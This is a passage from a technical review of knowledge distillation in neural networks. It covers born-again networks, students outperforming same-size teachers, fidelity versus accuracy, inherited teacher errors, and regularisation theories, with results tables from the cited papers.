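Hidden-layer matching also became common in language models. In *TinyBERT*, Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019) compressed BERT, a twelve-layer transformer then standard for language tasks, into a four-layer student that learned from every third layer of the teacher. The student matched the teacher's hidden states through a learned linear map, much like the regressor in FitNets, and also matched its attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others. As in FitNets, training on a task's outputs came after hidden-layer matching.

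More recent results are mixed. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues described earlier, matching hidden layers helped students on MNLI but hurt students that turned data into sentences. Both kinds of student started from random weights, so matching hidden layers does not always help a student with a poor starting point.

### When matching hidden layers is worthwhile

Matching hidden layers has helped most when the student could not learn well from the labels and outputs, as with the thin networks of 2014, or had no class probabilities to copy, as with the image generator. A classifier that already trains well usually gets most of the benefit from matching the teacher's outputs. The main exception is contrastive methods, which do not require the student to reproduce the teacher's exact features.

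Matching hidden layers is riskiest when a narrow student must reproduce a much wider layer near the teacher's output until the end of training, especially if the teacher learned a different task. FitNets avoids most of this risk because it takes its hint from a middle layer and drops it before the second stage of training.

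## Students that beat teachers of their own size

The FitNets students differed from their teacher in depth, width, filter size and training method, and any of these differences could have contributed to their higher accuracy. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained a teacher on the labels, then trained a student with the same architecture from new random weights, using only the teacher's outputs as targets. On CIFAR-100, one teacher had an error rate of 17.69% and its student had 16.69%.

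In this design, training the student on the labels alone would only produce another network like the teacher. The student's margin over the teacher should therefore equal the gain from distillation, apart from chance.

### Born-again networks

The name "born-again" comes from "born-again trees", a 1996 method by Breiman and Shang that trains one decision tree to copy the combined predictions of many. Yim, Joo and colleagues had already reported in 2017 that a student could beat a teacher of the same design, but their student matched relations between hidden layers. The born-again students matched only the teacher's class probabilities, at a temperature of 1, and followed the teacher's training schedule.

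Most of the networks were DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. In a name such as DenseNet-90-60, the first number is the depth and the second is the number of channels each layer adds. The table gives CIFAR-100 error rates. The two students trained on outputs alone differ only in their random seed.

| Network | Teacher | Outputs only, first student | Outputs only, second student | Outputs and labels |
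|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.61% | 17.68% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 16.62% | 16.93% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.26% | 16.50% |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.13% | 16.41% |

All twelve students beat their teachers. A single comparison would be weak evidence, since a one-point difference is only about 1.9 standard errors on 10,000 test images, and the two DenseNet-112-33 students differ from each other by 0.66 points. Finding the same result across four networks is stronger evidence. But each teacher was trained only once, so if a teacher scored low by chance, all three of its students would look better by comparison.

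Adding the labels made the students slightly worse. The teachers generally classified every training image correctly, so their outputs already contained the labels.

Furlanello and colleagues also trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-100. Three of the four students improved on their teachers, by 0.62 to 0.94 points, and the fourth did 0.05 points worse.

The CIFAR-10 results are much weaker. The paper describes the students' error as "systematically lower or equal", but three of the eight students did worse than their teachers. DenseNet-90-60 improved from 3.81% to 3.50%, for example, while DenseNet-80-120 went from 3.37% to 3.54%. The three that did worse were the three largest networks. This may be a coincidence, because only one of the eight changes is larger than one standard error.

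### Repeated generations

A student can in turn teach another student. DenseNet-80-80's error went from 16.26% in the first generation to 16.30% in the second and 15.50% in the third, while DenseNet-90-60's fell from 16.62% to 16.44% and then rose to 16.72%. Across all four DenseNets, four of the seven steps from one generation to the next lowered the error, two raised it and one left it unchanged.

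Furlanello and colleagues call these improvements "inconsistent but positive" and report that they level off after a few generations. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020), however, states that predictions can improve consistently with each generation, and attributes this to teacher predictions becoming more uncertain and varied. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024) also describes additional gains from repetition and examines how large they can become.

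The 15.50% result was the best of the single networks in these experiments, so it is probably due in part to selection. Averaging the predictions of several generations worked more reliably. An ensemble of three DenseNet-80-80 generations reached 15.14%.

### Do class similarities carry the gain?

Hinton and colleagues had attributed the value of soft targets to their information about wrong answers, such as how much a cat resembles a dog. Born-again training allows a clean test of this explanation. Soft targets also give more weight to images on which the teacher is confident, as the FitNets curriculum does, and this weighting alone might explain the gain.

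Two controls separate the possibilities. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for truck.

- **Confidence weighting** trains the student on the true labels but weights each image by the teacher's highest probability, here 0.90. The student learns nothing about dogs or trucks from the teacher.
- **Shuffling** keeps the 0.90 for cat but rearranges the other probabilities, so that truck might get 0.08 and dog 0.02. The student still learns how uncertain the teacher is, but no longer which classes are alike.

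| Network | Teacher | Full outputs | Confidence weighting | Shuffled wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.42% | 17.43% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 17.16% | 16.84% |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 17.12% | 16.34% |
| Average gain (points) | | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.38 |

Students with shuffled targets kept about 38% of the average gain, and all four still beat their teachers. Class similarities therefore seem to account for more than half of the gain, but not all of it. The split is rough because the differences are small. The share kept is 45% with the other set of output-only students as the reference.

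Confidence weighting had little effect. Furlanello and colleagues report that it helped three of the four networks, but their figures show two improvements, one tie and one loss. It may have had little chance of working, because a teacher that fits every training image is probably confident about most of them, which would make the weights nearly equal.

### Adding depth to a born-again student

The same study contains a later test of the FitNets idea. Some students had more or fewer layers than their teacher, DenseNet-90-60, but the same hidden state size at each transition between blocks, so a student with twice the layers added half as many channels per layer. Other students had a different compression factor, which sets how many channels remain after each transition.

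| Student | Parameters | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| Half the layers | 21.2M | 16.95% |
| Same design as teacher | same as teacher | 16.69% |
| Twice the layers | 13.7M | 16.43% |
| Three times the layers | 12.9M | 16.64% |
| Four times the layers | 12.6M | 16.64% |
| 0.75 × compression factor | 10.1M | 17.30% |
| 0.5 × compression factor | 5.1M | 19.83% |
| 1.5 × compression factor | 80.5M | 18.89% |

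The student with twice as many layers as its teacher is also thinner and smaller, like a FitNet, and beat the teacher by 1.26 points. (The paper gives the teacher 16.1 million parameters in one table and 22.4 million in another, but the student has fewer than either figure.) A student with no added depth beat the teacher by 1.00 points, so depth accounts for at most about a fifth of the margin. The 0.26-point difference between the two students is 26 test images, well within the variation between seeds. The student with half the layers also beat the teacher.

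This does not show that depth was equally unimportant in FitNets, where the teacher had only five layers. A 90-layer network probably has less to gain from further depth. The experiment also did not include a deeper network trained on the labels alone, which might have done just as well.

Only some parts of the network could be made thinner without increasing the error. Halving the compression factor raised the error to 19.83%, 2.14 points above the teacher's. By contrast, DenseNet-112-33, with about 6.3 million parameters, reached an error of 16.95% after learning from a teacher with the same architecture.

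Furlanello and colleagues also tried adding a loss on the distance between the student's and teacher's activations, which resembles hint training. They found it slightly but consistently worse than matching the outputs alone, though they give no figures.

### Beating a weak teacher

In another experiment, wide residual networks of different sizes served as teachers for DenseNet-90-60. Trained on the labels alone, DenseNet-90-60 has an error of 17.69%, so we can calculate both its margin over each teacher and its gain from distillation.

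| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Margin over teacher (points) | Distillation gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-1 | 30.05% | 24.93% | +5.12 | −7.24 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 25.32% | 18.49% | +6.83 | −0.80 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-5 | 20.88% | 17.52% | +3.36 | +0.17 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 19.08% | 16.79% | +2.29 | +0.90 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | +1.00 | +1.00 |

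Every student exceeded its teacher, but the two with the largest margins would have done better without one. The weakest teacher's student beat it by more than five points but made 724 more mistakes than the same DenseNet trained on the labels. A student can therefore exceed its teacher whether distillation hurts, as it did here, or helps, as in the one-point success in the last row.

In the fourth row, Wide-ResNet-28-10 was 1.39 points worse than the DenseNet trained on its own, but as a teacher it improved the DenseNet by 0.90 points. A teacher can therefore help a student that would have beaten it anyway, provided the teacher isn't too weak.

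The word "exceeds" poses a similar problem when models are trained with privacy protection. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) compared ways to train models that assign diagnostic codes to hospital discharge summaries. The teachers had 3 billion parameters and learned with added noise, which limits what anyone can infer about a single patient. The students had 1 billion parameters and learned from synthetic notes and the teachers' outputs. With the loosest privacy limit, the student scored 0.330 on micro-F1, a measure of accuracy across all codes, and its teacher scored 0.321.

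The same 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.521 when trained on the real notes without noise, so the student beat only a teacher badly weakened by noise. A fairer baseline is the small model trained directly with noise under the same privacy limit, which scored 0.304. Distillation was useful here because it improved on that model's score by 0.026, not because the student beat the teacher.

### Replications and failures on images

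Experiments where the student and teacher have the same design are also open to doubt when the teacher is weak. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) point out in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* that one earlier study's ResNet-50 teacher reached only 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while its student reached 81.3%. Their own teacher, a smaller ResNet-18, reached 95.57%.

Students still beat these stronger teachers, but by smaller margins. ResNet-18 improved from 95.57% to 95.84%, averaged over three runs, and from 97.15% to 97.40% when both networks trained on heavily altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-100, the best results rose from 76.30% to 77.73% without the altered copies and from 78.22% to 80.71% with them.

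Pham and colleagues tried twelve combinations of network, image alteration and label weight on CIFAR-10. The first student beat its teacher in eleven of them, but a second round of distillation improved on the first round in only three. They kept the version of each network with the highest test accuracy, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

The networks were also trained without a teacher, using SAM, an optimiser that favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. With unaltered images, ResNet-18 reached 96.25% accuracy, well above the distilled student. With altered images, the two methods performed about equally well. A better optimiser may therefore improve a network as much as a teacher of the same size can.

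In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) found that distilling one ResNet-18 into another throughout training did not help on ImageNet. The student's error was 30.57%, compared with 30.24% for a ResNet-18 trained on the labels alone, a difference of about one standard error. When they stopped distillation partway through and finished training on the labels, the error fell to 29.01%. This was 1.23 points better than training on the labels alone, or about four standard errors. They suspect that a small network on a hard dataset cannot fit both the labels and the teacher, and that late in training it fits the labels less well in order to match the teacher.

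Repeated distillation did not help the smallest networks either. After five generations on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-8 had an error of 13.47%, compared with 12.57% for the same network trained from scratch. Each student was trained to match its teacher's attention maps as well as its outputs. Five generations of output distillation did lower the error of a larger network, WRN-16-2, from 6.43% to 6.10%.

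Cho and Hariharan also compared ensembles of successive generations with ensembles of independently trained networks, which the born-again study did not do. For WRN-16-2, the five generations together had an error of 5.18%, while five independent networks had 4.87%. Successive generations may make too many of the same mistakes. For someone who has enough compute to run an ensemble, training the members separately is simpler and works better.

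### Language models trained from scratch

Born-again training also worked on language models, but only when the students learned from both the teacher and the real text. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, it lowered the test perplexity of an LSTM (an older type of language model) from 71.87 to 68.56, and that of a smaller model from 80.05 to 76.97. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts each next word, so lower is better. Furlanello and colleagues suggest that the real text was necessary because these teachers, unlike the image classifiers, were far from fitting their training data perfectly.

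In *BabyLlama-2*, Tastet and Timiryasov (2024) tested whether a transformer trained on limited data could beat teachers of its own size. Their models had 345 million parameters and were trained on 9.5 million words. Each student learned from the text and from the averaged logits of two teachers with the same architecture. One student averaged 64.0 over a set of language tests, while its teachers averaged 61.3 and 63.6. Another averaged 64.2, while its teachers averaged 62.9 and 63.1.

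To check whether the teachers were simply badly tuned, Tastet and Timiryasov trained another 265 models with different settings. The best of them averaged 62.9, below both students. But two averaged teachers form a small ensemble, so the students' result is not a strict test of whether a student can beat a single teacher of its own size.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained a single teacher with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens. They carefully tuned its learning rate, number of epochs and regularisation, and it reached a loss of 3.57 on held-out text. They then used the teacher to generate new text and trained a fresh student of the same design on a mixture of real and generated text. The student reached a loss of 3.44, an improvement of 0.13, which is about 16 times the standard deviation between runs.

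The student processed about four times as many tokens as the teacher, counting repeats. Extra training alone probably does not explain its lead, because repeating the real text too often made the models overfit.

The student needed the real text to beat its teacher. In a separate comparison, a less well-tuned teacher had a loss of 3.71. Its student reached 3.44 when trained on equal amounts of real and generated text, but 4.07 on generated text alone. A student trained only on its teacher's output can at best reproduce the teacher, including its errors. The born-again image students also had no labels, but they trained on the real photographs.

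Gains also appear when data is plentiful. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained students and teachers of the same design on 50 billion tokens each, at four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with the same model trained without a teacher, the students improved perplexity by 0.1% to 1.2% on text like their training data and by 0.5% to 7.1% on other text. Accuracy on standard tests rose by 1.3% to 3.1% in relative terms. Students generally did worse when they learned from the teacher's outputs alone.

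These figures are gains over the same model trained alone, and the student's margin over its teacher can be smaller. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained alone had a perplexity of 12.2 on familiar text and its teacher had 12.1, so a 1.0% improvement only brings the student level with the teacher. Lu and Liu also chose the best of six weights for the teacher's outputs separately for each type of test, which favours the students.

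The teacher was also trained on different text. Each model's training data was a separate random sample from a pool of at least 300 billion tokens, so on average the teacher and student shared at most a sixth of their data. Some of the student's improvement may come from documents that only the teacher was trained on, whereas the born-again teacher and student were trained on the same images.

### Models that learn from themselves

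Since about 2025, researchers have also used "self-distillation" for methods in which a finished language model continues training on its own outputs. The student starts with the teacher's weights instead of random ones, so these experiments test something different from the born-again ones.

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained each model on its own solutions without checking whether they were correct. The share of problems in a coding benchmark that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved on the first attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. All six models they tested improved, by 2.1 to 12.9 percentage points.

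The models trained on solutions they had written at an adjusted temperature, in most cases with the least likely tokens excluded. This training changed the Qwen model in a way that no single temperature setting could reproduce, since the best temperature for the original model raised its score only to 43.5%.

In another version, the teacher is the same model with the correct solution added to its prompt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 800 correct answers that it had written with the solutions in its prompt. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. When it was trained instead on 800 correct answers written without them, it scored 51.0%.

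The answers written with help were about a sixth as long and contained far fewer words such as "wait" and "perhaps". The model had learned to write as if it had been given the solution, and it expressed doubt and checked its work much less often. With the solution in view, it had answered 98% of a set of difficult problems correctly, compared with 30% without it. A teacher can therefore make its student worse even when the teacher is far more accurate.

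## Why a student must disagree with its teacher to beat it

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have exactly the teacher's accuracy. The born-again students beat their teachers, so they cannot have been perfect copies, even though copying was all that their training rewarded. The argument has three steps:

1. If student and teacher give the same answer to every test input, their accuracies are equal.
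2. Any difference in accuracy must therefore come from inputs on which their answers differ.
3. A student that beats its teacher has therefore failed to imitate it exactly.

### Counting the disagreements

The student's accuracy is the share of inputs that both networks get right plus the share that only the student gets right. The teacher's accuracy is the share that both get right plus the share that only the teacher gets right. Subtracting one from the other gives

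margin = share where only the student is right − share where only the teacher is right

Inputs that both networks get wrong have no effect on the margin, even if their wrong answers differ.

FitNet 4 classified 9,161 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its teacher classified 9,018 correctly. The difference of 143 is the number of the teacher's mistakes that the student corrected minus the number of new mistakes it made. The student could have corrected anywhere from 143 of the teacher's 982 mistakes, while making no new ones, to all 982, while making 839 new ones. If the two networks' mistakes were independent, it would have corrected about 900 and made about 757 new ones. Romero and colleagues report only the accuracies, so the actual numbers are unknown.

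The split also affects how easily chance could explain the lead. The standard error of the lead is roughly the square root of the number of images that exactly one network gets right. If the two networks made mistakes independently, it would be about 41 images, which matches the earlier estimate of 0.41 points, and the lead would be 3.5 standard errors. If the student corrected 400 of the teacher's mistakes and added 257 of its own, the standard error would be only 26 images, and the lead would be 5.6 standard errors.

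When two classifiers disagree in a task with two classes, exactly one of them is right, so we can work out how often each is right in those cases from their accuracies and agreement rate. Stanton and colleagues trained LSTMs to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then distilled them into students of the same design. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and agreement rates.

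| Networks in teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Disagreement | Only student right | Only teacher right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.36% | 80.35% | 13.51% | 7.25% | 6.26% |
| 3 | 81.81% | 81.13% | 10.17% | 4.75% | 5.42% |
| 5 | 82.22% | 81.17% | 9.21% | 4.08% | 5.13% |

The student of the single network scored one point higher than its teacher, but the two disagreed on 13.5% of the reviews, and the teacher was right in almost half of those cases. The students of the ensembles disagreed with their teachers less often and scored lower than they did.

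### What "failing to imitate" means

The three steps are sound, but the conclusion is about test inputs, whereas the student learns to copy its teacher on training inputs. It can copy the teacher perfectly on those and still behave differently on new images. In one experiment by Stanton and colleagues, a student matched its teacher almost perfectly on the CIFAR-100 training images but agreed with it on fewer than 80% of the test images.

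Even a very small failure to match the teacher can change the student's answer. Suppose a teacher gives a photograph a probability of 0.51 for dog and 0.49 for cat, and the student reverses the two. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only 0.0008, but the teacher chooses dog and the student chooses cat. Conversely, a student that is far more confident than its teacher can assign very different probabilities and still choose the same class every time.

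The true labels are another source of disagreement, because they correct the teacher's mistakes on training images. Agarwal and colleagues give them as one reason their jet-tagging students could beat a teacher. But students trained without labels can also beat their teachers, as Stanton and colleagues found when both had the same architecture. Adding labels made these students more accurate but did not consistently change how often they agreed with their teachers.

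Disagreement is necessary for a student to win, but it isn't sufficient. An identity in Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, shows why for models that predict numbers. Let t₀ be the correct output, t the teacher's and s the student's, and let E be the average over all inputs. Rearranged, the identity is

E[(t₀ − s)²] = E[(t₀ − t)²] + E[(s − t)²] − 2E[(t₀ − t)(s − t)]

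The left side is the student's error, and the first term on the right is the teacher's. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the other two terms are zero. Otherwise, the second term increases the error, and the third reduces it if the student departs from the teacher towards the correct output. If the correct output is 5 and the teacher predicts 3, a student that predicts 4 has a squared error of 4 + 1 − 4 = 1. A student that predicts 2 is just as far from the teacher, but its error is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9.

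Hara and Hino then study small two-layer networks in which the correct output depends on a factor that the teacher cannot represent. They prove that strengthening this factor raises the student's true error but changes neither its training nor how well it appears to match the teacher. A student trained only on the teacher's outputs therefore cannot detect this kind of gap, and a good imitation score does not reveal it either.

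Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, prove a related result about the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on its training data. Under a technical condition,

student's gap ≥ c × teacher's gap − K/η

where c and η are positive constants, c is at most 1, and K measures how far the student's training process diverges from the teacher's. A student can therefore have a much smaller gap than its teacher only if K is large. This is not a result about accuracy, since a model that fits its training data badly can also have a small gap.

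### Fidelity and its measures

Stanton and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how closely a student matches its teacher's predictions, as distinct from the student's accuracy. They measure it in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of test inputs on which the two networks choose the same class. Predictive KL is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's, so it also reflects the classes that neither network chooses.

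High agreement with a teacher does not prove that a student has copied it. If three independently trained networks have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, the weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. To account for this, the experimenters distilled a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher. The second student often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as the first student did, so much of the agreement came from different networks getting the same images right.

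In one easy case, a student did learn to copy its teacher almost exactly. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network trained on only 200 MNIST digits and 84% to 86% accurate. The student had the same design and learned the teacher's answers for the full MNIST training set and up to about 700,000 more images of handwriting. It agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits. Despite the extra images, it was no more accurate than the teacher, apart from chance variation, because it had only the teacher's answers to learn from.

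### When closer copying lowers accuracy

On CIFAR-100, Stanton and colleagues distilled a 56-layer residual network, ResNet-56, into another of the same design. With only the original training images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. They then added up to 50,000 generated images, with the teacher's predictions as targets. The student's agreement with the teacher rose, though it stayed below 80%, and its accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

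When the teacher was an ensemble of three ResNet-56 networks, the extra images raised agreement and slightly raised accuracy. The identity for the margin explains the difference. When an ensemble and a single student disagree, the ensemble is usually right more often, so removing disagreements tends to help the student. A single teacher the same size as the student has no such advantage, and copying it more closely can remove more of the student's correct answers than mistakes.

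Even with a better teacher, the student that agreed with it more was not always more accurate. In another experiment, the researchers split the CIFAR-100 training images in half and trained teacher ensembles on one half. Students distilled on that half were more accurate than students distilled on the other half, but agreed with their teachers less.

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, dispute part of this account. They trained students with the same architecture as the teacher on only a fraction of its data and found that students with higher fidelity also had larger distillation gains, although none matched the teacher perfectly. The two results are compatible because a teacher that has seen much more data, like an ensemble, is far ahead of what the student could learn alone, so copying it helps. The study also compared distillation gains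 rather than the students' margins over the teacher.

When teacher and student learn from the same data, the link between their agreement and the gains can disappear. Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, found about the same agreement in all four pairs of residual networks on CIFAR-10, whatever their gains. But the largest gain was only 0.21 points, so there was little to explain.

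### Why students don't match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues rule out small size as the main reason a student fails to match its teacher, since a student with the teacher's own architecture could in principle copy it exactly by having the same weights. Making the students of ensembles much deeper raised their agreement with their teachers by only about 2 to 3 points.

Their evidence points to optimisation instead. When they added 50,000 artificial images, the ResNet-56 student no longer fully matched its teacher even on its training images, agreeing on 95% of them. With a combination of rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, agreement fell to about 60%. More varied training images show the student more of the teacher's behaviour, but they also make that behaviour harder to learn.

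A smaller network, ResNet-20, could not match a teacher with the same architecture, even when trained on ordinary shifted and mirrored images. It agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. Switching the optimiser from gradient descent with momentum to Adam reduced agreement.

The researchers then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. With up to 25% of the teacher's weights in the mixture, training still settled on a poor match. With 37.5%, the student matched the teacher almost perfectly. Gradient descent could therefore find a near-perfect solution from nearby, but not from an ordinary random start. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference, with test agreement of 77.1% compared with 77.2% from unrelated random weights.

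This is strong evidence that optimisation limits copying when students disagree with their teachers on the training data. It does not explain why the ResNet-56 student, which matched its teacher almost perfectly on the original training images, still differed from it on the test images. Matching the teacher on the training images did not determine how the student would classify new ones.

### Agreement in language models

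Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, looked for the same relationship in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured agreement by how often student and teacher gave the same final answer. For mathematical problems, they also used BLEU to measure how much the written reasoning overlapped.

On all six sets of math problems, students that agreed more with their teachers tended to do worse, with rank correlations from −0.09 to −0.63, two of which were statistically significant. On eight sets of common-sense questions, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was significant. Overlap in their mathematical reasoning predicted performance no better, with correlations from −0.25 to 0.01.

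These correlations combine results from students that differ in size, teacher and training method, so they cannot show that copying the teacher less would improve any particular student. The teacher's outputs still matter. When the experimenters added heavy random noise to the teacher's logits, one student's average score on the math problems fell from 55.87% to 5.85%.

### Mistakes that students inherit

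A student that learns from its teacher's predictions can also learn the teacher's mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with their six teachers and five students, which had to recognise the sprays of particles, or jets, produced by top quarks. They set every network to accept half of the top-quark jets, then counted the background jets it accepted by mistake. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without the teacher.

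ParT, the weakest teacher, is the most revealing case because all five of its students beat it. Based on its published rejection rate, ParT accepted about 513 background jets. The table gives each student's average number of mistakes over three runs, with training alone before the arrow and distillation after it.

| Student | Mistakes shared with teacher | Mistakes only the student makes | Total |
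|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 329 → 372 | 185 → 87 | 514 → 459 |
| LorentzNet | 311 → 378 | 178 → 76 | 489 → 454 |
| Small ParT | 347 → 373 | 179 → 105 | 526 → 478 |
| MIParT | 330 → 371 | 163 → 87 | 493 → 458 |
| L-GATr-slim | 331 → 370 | 145 → 71 | 476 → 441 |

Trained alone, the Transformer avoided 184 of the teacher's mistakes and made 185 that the teacher didn't, so the two were almost equally accurate. After distillation, it avoided only 141 of the teacher's mistakes but made just 87 new ones, for a total of 54 fewer mistakes than the teacher. Distillation removed more than twice as many harmful disagreements as useful ones. A student can therefore overtake its teacher by becoming more like it, as long as the two still disagree on some examples.

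Some jets are hard for every network, so a student can share its teacher's mistakes without inheriting them. To check, the researchers looked at background jets that one teacher accepted and another rejected. Students were more likely to accept such a jet if their own teacher had accepted it, so at least some of their mistakes came from that particular teacher.

The researchers sorted the real top-quark jets by how confident the strongest teacher was in the right answer. Distillation helped students on most of these jets, but not on the tenth where the teacher was least confident, about half of which it mistook for background. Students trained alone did better than the teacher on that tenth, and distillation pulled them towards the teacher's errors. Someone who cares mainly about unusual cases could be worse off with the distilled student, even though its overall score is higher.

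Inherited mistakes also make a student less useful for checking its teacher. Of ParT's roughly 513 false alarms, the Transformer trained alone would catch about 184 and the distilled one about 141, even though the distilled Transformer is the more accurate of the two. These counts ignore the real top-quark jets that each network would wrongly reject. A student that beats its teacher is a good replacement for it, but a separately trained network may be better at catching the teacher's mistakes.

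Whether a student inherits a particular error can depend on the training loss. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained teacher language models to end a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs, a mistake their students almost never made. The students then wrote their own lists and learned from the teachers' probabilities for each token.

Forward KL and reverse KL are two ways to compare the teacher's probabilities with the student's. Forward KL weights differences by the teacher's probabilities, so it pushes the student towards whatever the teacher often does. Reverse KL weights them by the student's, so a choice the student almost never makes has little influence on training. After 42 training steps, forward KL raised the students' error rates by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL raised them by less than 0.05 points.

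Reverse KL can delay a student's learning of its teacher's error without preventing it. Given five times as much training, one student learned the error in three of eight runs. Students from the same model family that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of their outputs reached at least half the teacher's error rate within the original 42 steps.

An ordinary test may miss the inherited error because language models are often tested with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. A model that ends a list early 20% of the time still finishes it correctly under greedy decoding if continuing is always the more likely choice. Li and colleagues found that greedy tests missed the error in the Qwen3 students, and they recommend also testing distilled models on randomly sampled outputs. A student that beats its teacher on a greedy benchmark could still make the teacher's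 mistake in everyday use.

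## Explanations of the student's improvement

Random disagreements with its teacher would usually lower a student's accuracy, so distillation must somehow move the student away from its teacher in a useful direction. Researchers have proposed that distillation acts as a regulariser, averages out wrong labels, combines the features of two networks or makes training more efficient. These explanations could all be true at once, but most of the proofs concern models far simpler than the networks in the experiments.

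### Stronger regularisation

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, gave the first theoretical analysis of self-distillation. They studied models that predict numbers, where training picks the simplest function (for example, the least curved) whose average squared error on the training data is within a fixed tolerance.

The training labels are a mixture of patterns, some easier than others for a simple function to follow. Fitting the model multiplies each pattern by

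d / (d + c)

where d is larger for simpler patterns and c is a positive number that depends on the tolerance. A student fits the teacher's predictions instead of the labels, so it shrinks every pattern a second time. With c = 0.1, the teacher keeps 0.91 of a pattern with d = 1 and 0.50 of a pattern with d = 0.1. If c stays the same, the student keeps 0.83 and 0.25. In the full model c changes from round to round, but the weaker pattern still shrinks faster.

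If the weak patterns are mostly noise, shrinking them improves the predictions, but repeated distillation eventually removes real signal too. In a demonstration with 11 noisy points from a sine curve, the fit improved at first and then became too flat. After the fourth fit, the model predicted zero everywhere, because its targets had become so small that this was within the tolerance.

Mobahi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they distilled neural image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for more than ten rounds. Accuracy on the original training labels fell, while test accuracy rose and then fell.

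If the tolerance is exactly zero, the teacher reproduces the labels and the student learns nothing different. The paper also proves that one round of ordinary regression, with a suitably changed measure of similarity between inputs, gives the same function as several rounds of distillation. In this setting, distillation is therefore one way to obtain a regulariser that someone could in principle have chosen directly.

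### Two convergence factors

Neural networks often train without an explicit penalty on complexity. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) showed in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* that gradient descent alone can have an effect similar to such a penalty. They analysed a linear model, which learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. If the eigenvalue λ measures the variation in a direction, then after training time t the model has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the labels' component in that direction.

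The student learns from what the teacher has learned, so its share is the product of two such factors, one for the student's training time t and one for the teacher's training time T:

(1 − e^(−λt)) × (1 − e^(−λT))

The table works this out for a strong direction and a weak one.

| Model | Share learned, λ = 1 | Share learned, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trained for time 3 | 0.950 | 0.259 |
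| Student, also trained for time 3 | 0.903 | 0.067 |
| Teacher, stopped at time 2.33 | 0.903 | 0.208 |

Stopping the teacher's training early would not give the same network as the student. When the two have learned the same amount in the strong direction, the student has learned only a third as much as the teacher in the weak one. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that whenever the two match in the stronger direction, the student has always learned less in the weaker one.

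Distillation can help when the weak direction contains noise and hurt when it contains true signal. Suppose the labels contain a true signal of size 1 in the strong direction and pure noise of size 1 in the weak one. The squared error is then 0.05² + 0.259² ≈ 0.07 for the teacher trained for time 3 and 0.097² + 0.067² ≈ 0.014 for the student. If the weak direction contains true signal instead, the errors are about 0.55 for the teacher and 0.88 for the student.

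Wrong labels follow no pattern that many images share, so they tend to lie in weak directions. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this by mislabelling part of CIFAR-100. The teacher had low confidence on the mislabelled images, and the student fitted them even less well. A ResNet-56 student scored 3% higher than a teacher with the same architecture.

They also compared the probabilities that student and teacher gave to the teacher's predicted class for each example, in more than 20 combinations of datasets and networks. In most cases, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence. Where an image classifier had low confidence, its student's confidence was usually even lower, on the training images, the test images or both. In most of the language tasks, the student was even more confident than the teacher on examples where the teacher's confidence was already high. The pattern held under changes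 to the batch size, learning rate and length of training, but it did not appear in some language tasks where the two networks had different architectures.

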